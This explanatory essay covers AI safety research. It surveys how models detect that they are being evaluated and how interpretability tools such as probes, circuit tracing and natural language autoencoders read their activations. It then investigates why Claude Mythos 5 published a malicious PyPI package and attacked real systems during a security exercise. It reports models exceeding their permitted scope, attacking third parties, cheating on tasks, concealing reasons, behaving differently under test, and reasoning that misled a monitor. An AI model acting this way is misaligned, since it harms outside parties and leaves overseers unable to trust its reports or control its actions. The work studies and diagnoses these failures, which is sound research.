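An agent may also correctly suspect that a rerun is a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The same six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in most attempts at the test but in fewer than a quarter of the real cases.

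Suspecting a test may not have been enough to hurt the models' performance. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the models' performance didn't change significantly. Telling them what the test measured had a large effect, improving performance if the description was correct and lowering it if it was wrong. According to Infobae, models that guessed the true purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because a model that suspects a trick has reason to ignore a warning. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and the sample of six models was small.

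Other models may respond differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. With an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% instead of 57%. Because the line mentions behaviour, it may have revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

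Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed sentences about being tested partway through the reasoning of models with public weights, and that this had limited effect on behaviour. Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences also had little effect, so a weak result from adding sentences isn't strong evidence that suspicion of being tested is harmless.

Reruns look more natural when they start from real material. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, kept the history and had a new model write only the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, models recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time when asked, but in these reruns they detected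 an evaluation about as often as in real use. Longer reruns are harder to disguise because somebody has to supply the results of every command. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated results can reveal the test even when the conversation is real, Infobae reports.

The programmer has an advantage here because the agent can work on a real copy of the shop's code with real tools. Even so, an edit can make the agent suspicious if it looks planted, as a voucher test headed "THIS TEST IS CURRENT" does. If the agent says it may be under evaluation in 5% of the unedited reruns and 40% of the edited ones, the edit has changed the agent's suspicion as well as whether the voucher test looks current. The programmer should try again with a less conspicuous edit, such as dating the voucher test last week.

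## Reading the system's internal activations

An agent may suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Counting its remarks about being tested would miss this suspicion, but the activations might still contain signs of it. Recomputing the activations yields only thousands of numbers for each token, so researchers have built several kinds of tool to interpret them. The more a tool is meant to reveal, the harder its output is to check. A probe answers one question chosen beforehand, circuit tracing produces a graph, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces paragraphs of English.

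### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one piece of information in a model's activations. Models process each token in a series of stages, called layers. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token at one layer, the simplest probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability.

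To find out whether the voucher agent represented the test as outdated, the programmer could gather 1,000 test files that people have judged outdated or current, run the model on each, and record its activations. Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the outdated files and low for the current ones. The programmer then tries the probe on files that weren't used in training. If it works on those too, they can apply it to the voucher run.

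The probe could pass this check and still be detecting something else. If most of the outdated files are long, it may be detecting length, so the programmer needs some short outdated files and some long current ones. An elaborate probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

But simple probes can miss things. When Boppana and colleagues tried to read a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, ordinary probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The probes that worked combined the activations of all the tokens so far and learned which ones to weight heavily. The choice of layer also mattered, and in DeepSeek-R1 the layers that revealed the answer were in the second half of the model. A probe may therefore find no sign of "outdated" because it was applied to the wrong tokens or the wrong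 layer.

A probe also can't detect a reason that nobody thought to look for. If the agent deleted the voucher test because it thought the test was a duplicate, a probe for "outdated" won't reveal that.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to show how a model got from its input to a particular output. Researchers first train another network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations $r$ in terms of features:

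$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, r + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $a$ is the strength of one feature, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any text. The second equation rebuilds the activations from the few active features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so one that responds to passages about rabbits is named "rabbit". They then estimate how much each active feature influenced later features and the output, and draw these estimates as an attribution graph.

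Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a version of this method to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from the hint in the trigonometry problem. The problem asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down. The model can't easily calculate this, and the prompt suggested the answer 4. The graph connected the 0.8 in the model's working to the suggested 4 and to the multiplication by 5 that came next (4 divided by 5 is 0.8). In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the 0.8 came from the 0.64.

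Both written solutions contain a plausible 0.8, so the text alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

To validate a graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the model itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Features reproduce the activations only approximately, and there may be no feature for the concept that mattered. Researchers also drop weak links to keep a graph readable, so an influence spread over hundreds of features can disappear from it.

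### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, turns it back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards them for bringing $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

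$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average every time.

This score does not require a description to be readable or true. In some early attempts, the text became garbled as the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these guesses, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions therefore take their style, and perhaps some of their assumptions, from one model's guesses about how models think. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

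The researchers checked the descriptions by editing them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with some related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. This worked only about half the time, and the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning.

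Another of their experiments is harder to explain away. A system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The internal state seems to have affected the answer through its content, as we would expect of a reason. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

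NLAs have also found signs of suspicion that a model didn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of runs of one coding test, descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. Descriptions suggested the same suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made tests more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

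These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned an evaluation. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake alone. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempts models to commit blackmail, it detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

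### Invented details and false descriptions

NLAs sometimes confabulate, or make up details. A description of the couplet included "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims about the input text. Claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods.

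Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input. But if a description of the voucher run includes the claim that the agent is looking for an excuse to delete the test, nobody has a text to compare that with. The error rate for claims about the input may not apply to claims about motives.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer outputs "the user is impatient" whenever an agent has failed twice, and the reconstructor maps those words back to the activation that follows two failures. The pair would score well even if the user were calm.

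Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. This is good evidence that the verbalizer's choice of words doesn't contain a hidden code. The finding doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because "the user is losing patience" could identify the same activation equally well and be just as false.

A verbalizer may also describe information from its own training instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggests that this happens, because it found that such tools may need training on the same data as the model they describe. This complicates one of the NLAs' best results. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had AI agents try to find it. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time,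 and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it may already have contained information about the motive. That matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the motive was active at a particular moment, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the model has it.

Benchmarks don't always detect this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a reader with only the transcript can solve existing benchmarks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to test for information that a model has but doesn't report. One task is to identify a writer's native language from an essay in English. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 different wordings, to check whether it can already report the answer from the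 text.

Other tools, called activation oracles, answer an investigator's questions about activations. They are convenient, but they can use the question itself to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. An unprompted mention of the test's age in a description is better evidence than a "yes" to "Does the agent think the test is outdated?"

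### Is the information used?

Even a true description of an activation may concern information the model did not use when it acted. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description by whether it is true of the activation, not by whether it describes what the model went on to compute. A probe has the same limitation, as Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment showed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured how different presence and use can be. They had five small models answer questions directly and again after written reasoning, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that were active both times. They then removed these shared features from the activations behind the direct answer and measured how much less probable the answer became:

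$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $r$ is the original activations, and $r'$ is the activations without the shared features. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost none.

The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of that effect. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were unrelated. The written reasoning also didn't always mention shared concepts that were important to the answer. An investigator who checks only whether the text and the activations involve similar concepts will therefore learn little about why the model answered as it did.

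However, a large $\Delta p$ doesn't show that the written reasoning was faithful. A feature that represents "the answer is B" could be active whether the reasoning was faithful or a rationalization, and removing it would make B less likely in either case. Wang and colleagues also included only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, so their results may not apply where the reasoning changed the answer.

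Changing the activations is still the best way to find out whether a model uses a particular piece of information. Adding a state shows that it can affect the output, while removing one that was already there comes closer to showing that the output depended on it. Neither is conclusive, because an edit can disturb other information or put the model into a state it would never normally reach. Removing a state may also have no effect, even if the model was using it, because another part of the model takes over.

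### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) asks which of a model's internal states it can report. The study uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J\,h))$$

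$J$ is the effect that a small change at this layer has on the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. $W_U$ is the model's own way of converting final activations into scores for words. Because $J$ is an average over many contexts, the lens finds concepts that the model is generally ready to express, including ones it doesn't express this time.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to swap one concept for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts that required an unstated step, so the model often used such concepts to reach its answer.

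A model may use a concept for one task and not for another. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
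| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. Swapping it made a difference only when the model had to name the language or work something out from it. To continue the passage, the model must have relied on information about the language that the swap didn't change.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. "Past" was also absent from the lens when the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, but appeared when the researchers asked when the events took place.

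Asking a model a question can therefore put information into a form that the model can report. If the programmer's agent mentions the two failed edits only when asked, the question may have made that answer possible. Even if the answer is correct, it wouldn't show that the agent had weighed the failures before it acted.

These reportable states are a small part of the activations. For a typical concept, the part that the lens captures accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance in how the model represents it. When the researchers asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping all the rest. This is a reason to be wary of an NLA's reconstruction score, since a description that accounts for 80% of the variance could still leave out the few percent that determined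 what the model reported.

The swaps also help test whether a system can use the same consideration in other decisions, which is part of the working criterion for a reason. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked about a country's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed to fit the new concept in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The lens may represent numbers badly, so a failed swap isn't good evidence that the model can't use a concept elsewhere. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes "the suite must pass".

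### More than one circuit can fit

More than one set of internal parts may exactly reproduce a system's behaviour. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. This is called the identifiability problem.

A small invented network shows how it can happen. The network outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and it has four internal units:

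| Unit | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| $u_1$ | At least one switch is on |
| $u_2$ | Both switches are on |
| $u_3$ | Only the left switch is on |
| $u_4$ | Only the right switch is on |

The network outputs 1 whenever $u_1 - u_2 + u_3 + u_4$ is greater than ½. If we remove $u_3$ and $u_4$, the output is still right for every setting of the switches, and the network seems to check whether any switch is on and then rule out the case where both are. If we remove $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead, the output is also always right, but the network seems to detect two separate cases. Each explanation predicts every output without using the units in the other.

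One reply is that an explanation only has to answer the question asked, at the level of detail the asker chose. If we want to know whether the right switch affects the output, both circuits give the same answer, so we can use either. Méloux and colleagues themselves allow that an explanation may be enough for practical purposes if it lets people predict and control the model.

This reply works when the competing circuits support the same answer to the investigator's question. If two circuits both lead from the failing voucher test to the delete command, the programmer can conclude that the failure mattered without choosing between them. But if one circuit starts from the failure and the other from the test's age, they imply different reasons for the agent's decision, and the programmer would have to rerun the decision to test both causes.

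### When the system's own words are in doubt

Internal tools can suggest an explanation that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. A probe would have helped only if someone had already thought to look for the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found training data like that.

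The tools can also help decide between an innocent explanation and a worrying one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model's own earlier result had influenced the answer more than the tool's had. The graph explains why the model answered 491 but not why it didn't mention the tool's result, which may be what a user most wants to know.

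Investigators still tend to trust text more than readings of internal activations. Anthropic considered its NLA readings in the Mythos 5 case only weak evidence. It puts the most trust in written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions because, it says, researchers have the most experience with these, while results from interpretability tools depend on technical details and are more open to interpretation.

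Researchers have planted hints and measured how often models fail to mention them in their written reasoning. This doesn't make the reasoning faithful, but it gives researchers some idea of how it misleads. They have no comparable error rate for an NLA's claims about motives. Written reasoning is also part of the run and can affect what the model does next, whereas another model produces an NLA description afterwards.

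NLAs also take a lot of compute to run on long transcripts. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens. An investigator therefore has to choose which moments to examine and may miss the one that mattered. For the voucher run, the obvious place to start is between the second failed edit and the delete command. If the descriptions there repeatedly refer to the failing suite but never to the test's age, the programmer has a hypothesis to check by changing the instruction and running the agent again.

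## One full investigation of why Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave it a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise by publishing a malicious package that the fictional company would install. It used PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

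It's fairly clear that Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise, and Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may even have intended a solution of this kind inside the simulation. It's harder to tell why the model went ahead despite encountering signs that the internet was real.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed this incident and two others, which it described as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 did regularly call the internet a simulation. The following week, The Record reported as fact that the agent had "mistakenly believed" it was within bounds.

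Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment, published on September 9 according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company also regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

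The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

There are at least four possible answers to the question of why the model carried on:

- Sincere error: it weighed the evidence fairly, concluded that the internet was simulated, and would have stopped if it had concluded otherwise.
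- Biased reasoning: it came to the same conclusion because it read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.
- Indifference: it would have gone ahead whether the internet was real or not.
- Knowing pretence: it had registered that the internet was real, and wrote the opposite to justify continuing.

More than one of these could be right, since the run lasted over 1,800 actions.

### What fresh copies made of the evidence

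At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not okay. It then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on. The text alone doesn't show whether it had honestly reconsidered or was making an excuse.

To check whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run separately, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address whether they were real for the other 27%.

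The model was therefore able to recognise the signs. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies were asked a question about each output, which didn't happen in the original run. They also didn't see the original run's opening instructions, which said there was no internet access. An unbiased reader who trusted those instructions would have discounted a single realistic output too.

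But that reader couldn't have discounted the realistic outputs indefinitely. Suppose the odds started at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real internet by $2^7 = 128$, making it more likely than a simulation. In practice it would take more than seven, because the outputs weren't independent, since a very elaborate simulation would produce them all.

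Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. It also treated signs that the internet was real as signs of a good simulation, so they couldn't show it that it was wrong. After coming across several real internet domains, it remarked that the simulation was elaborate. When security companies' machines installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. By then the model had seen much more evidence that the internet was real, so a fair reading of the evidence should have led it to acknowledge the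 possibility more often.

The answers also changed when compaction replaced the earlier text with a summary, which complicates this. The share fell to near zero just after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second.

### Private answers and follow-up questions

Anthropic then varied how it asked about harm. When it described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The model may have held back doubts when it expected people to read its answer. But promising privacy can also prompt a model to admit harm by suggesting that there is something to admit. A control question about a harm that plainly wasn't happening would help to distinguish these explanations.

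Timing made even less difference. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of answers given just after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions. Anthropic calls neither effect large.

Anthropic's follow-up questions are more informative. When the model admitted some chance of harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

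The question contained no new evidence about the internet, but a lower number made carrying on easier to defend. This is good evidence of bias in the model's answers, because a model that was giving way under questioning would have raised the number and admitted more.

### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 acted because it took the internet to be simulated, making the internet look more real should have made it act differently. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and running the model again for five turns. When the edits were made at action 67, where the model was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs. Edits that made the internet look more simulated didn't change that rate much either. In one rerun, the model noted that it might be dealing with the real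 PyPI and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

The 45% figure is a rough estimate. In another Anthropic measurement at the same point, the model went ahead on its next turn about 77% of the time. Language models graded both sets of results, and Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

The comparison is strong evidence against sincere error, though the model could write that a target may be real without concluding that it is. Anthropic also reran the model from this point and an earlier one, then asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 17% of answers after realistic cues, 10% with no cues and 3% after cues suggesting a simulation. The error ranges for 17% and 10% overlap. So realistic cues led the model to write down doubts, but may have done little to change how it answered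 a direct question about harm.

A blunter edit did change the model's behaviour. Anthropic inserted one line into a tool output to tell the model that the target was live on the public internet and wasn't a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

This is hard to explain if the model was completely indifferent, because an indifferent model would have had no reason to look for a simulated alternative. It also counts against knowing pretence, since a model that already knew the internet was real would have learned nothing from the line. One could reply that the line took away an excuse the model needed. The line may also have worked as an instruction, because saying that a system isn't part of the exercise sounds like a warning to leave it alone.

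Anthropic also tried inserting an actual instruction, a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and when three turns followed, it stopped 40% of the time. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

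Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started, and calls this a momentum effect. This effect is consistent with all four answers. For example, a sincerely mistaken model might decide that a simulated PyPI was within scope, and an indifferent one might obey an instruction only while it was recent. But the result helps explain how a doubt at action 81 could have so little influence on what the model did hundreds of actions later.

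### Signs in the activations

Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave some support to the idea that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), Anthropic found a "this is real" signal in the NLA's descriptions, although the surrounding text contained no doubt about the simulation.

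Anthropic also used a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where the model called its environment simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The two tools' results agree in direction, but the lens found only a small difference.

Anthropic also applied the NLA to the model's answers about harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that these descriptions may just summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

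The "real" signal may also have a benign reading. According to one description, the agent had confirmed that a real checkout page had loaded. "Real" could mean that the page was on the real internet, or just that it worked. Even if the model did represent the internet as real, it may not have used that information in its decision.

Mythos 5's system card, the safety report released with the model, makes it somewhat more credible that the model was knowingly pretending. Anthropic wrote there that its analyses indicated the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. But a model can register that an action is transgressive without having worked out whether the target is real. Anthropic's later assessment found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

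### Which answer is best?

| Result | Sincere error | Biased reasoning | Indifference | Knowing pretence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies recognised evidence that the original run explained away | Against | For | Fits | Fits |
| Acknowledgements of harm faded as the evidence grew | Against | For | Fits | Fits |
| The model lowered its estimate when asked why it was proceeding | Against | For | Fits | Fits |
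| Realistic cues changed the text but not the actions | Against | Fits | For | Fits |
| A flat statement stopped the original route | Fits | Fits | Against | Mostly against |
| Scope reminders quickly lost their effect | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The model admitted more when told that its answer was private | Slightly against | Fits | Fits | Slightly for |
| Some activation readings suggested "real" | Slightly against | Fits | Fits | Slightly for |

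Of the explanations in the table, sincere error fits the evidence worst. Nothing in the table counts against biased reasoning, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model often continued even when it had written in its reasoning that the target might be real. A full explanation seems to also require that the model tolerated some risk of harming people. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion and calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness.

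A simple model shows how far recklessness alone could go. Let $r$ be the probability that the system gives to its target being real, $H$ the harm it sees in attacking a real target, and $G$ the value it puts on completing the exercise. It continues when

$$rH < G$$

If the agent stops when it is certain that the target is real ($r = 1$), then $H$ must be greater than $G$. If it still continues when realistic cues raise $r$ to 0.5, then $H$ must be less than $2G$. An agent with $H$ between $G$ and $2G$ wouldn't knowingly attack a real target, but it would accept an even chance of doing so.

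This calculation does not require biased reasoning, so the evidence for bias comes from the other experiments, particularly the comparison with fresh copies and the follow-up questions. The model may have been knowingly pretending at some points in the run, but the evidence for that is weak, and the effect of the flat statement is hard to reconcile with it.

### The model that stopped

An internal Anthropic research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, caused another of the incidents. The machine it was supposed to attack shut down partway through the exercise. While looking for the machine, the model reached the real internet. It ran tests and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica and broke into an outside party's systems. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out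 of scope and stopped.

Reruns suggest that the model would usually have kept going, even though it appeared to have made an honest mistake and stopped as soon as it realised. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, and in none when the company's name was replaced with an invented one. The name therefore seems to have been the model's reason for stopping in the original run.

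It might have stopped later in many of the other runs. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%$$

and within 500 actions about 94%. If the decisions were closely linked, so that a run that ignored the name once would keep ignoring it, the total might never rise much above 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

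The model's mistake was much more typical than its recovery. When Anthropic replayed the part of the run in which the model examined the internet, the model concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. Its reading of the evidence seems biased here too. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real internet, while the model judged 31% that way in its original reasoning.

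Anthropic's reruns of this model are better evidence than the stop itself that it was less reckless than Mythos 5. Anthropic added an instruction that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, the model took that option within four turns after its target shut down.

The same method led to a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding a record of a long-established business hardly changed how often it acted against the company (69% before and 67% after). Adding a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was non-destructive reading. A forceful note from the user cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's conduct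 depended on whether it had permission, although it had almost never questioned its permission in its reasoning.

### A separate incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes another attack by Mythos 5, in late July 2026. This time the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. During a security exercise, the model tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. In August, AISI wrote that it couldn't yet be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, which was more cautious than Anthropic's July claim.

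The model's text varied during the attack. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a later passage in which the model called the consequences "genuine" and carried on. An investigator could support almost any of the four answers by quoting selectively.

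In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model's motives. The researchers started with the summary that a long-running agent works from after compaction. They added as many as 16 statements to it indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

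After about four edits, the model more often than not wrote that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 31%).

The findings support Anthropic's view that Mythos 5's statements about harm were a poor guide to what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues also favour a similar explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too.

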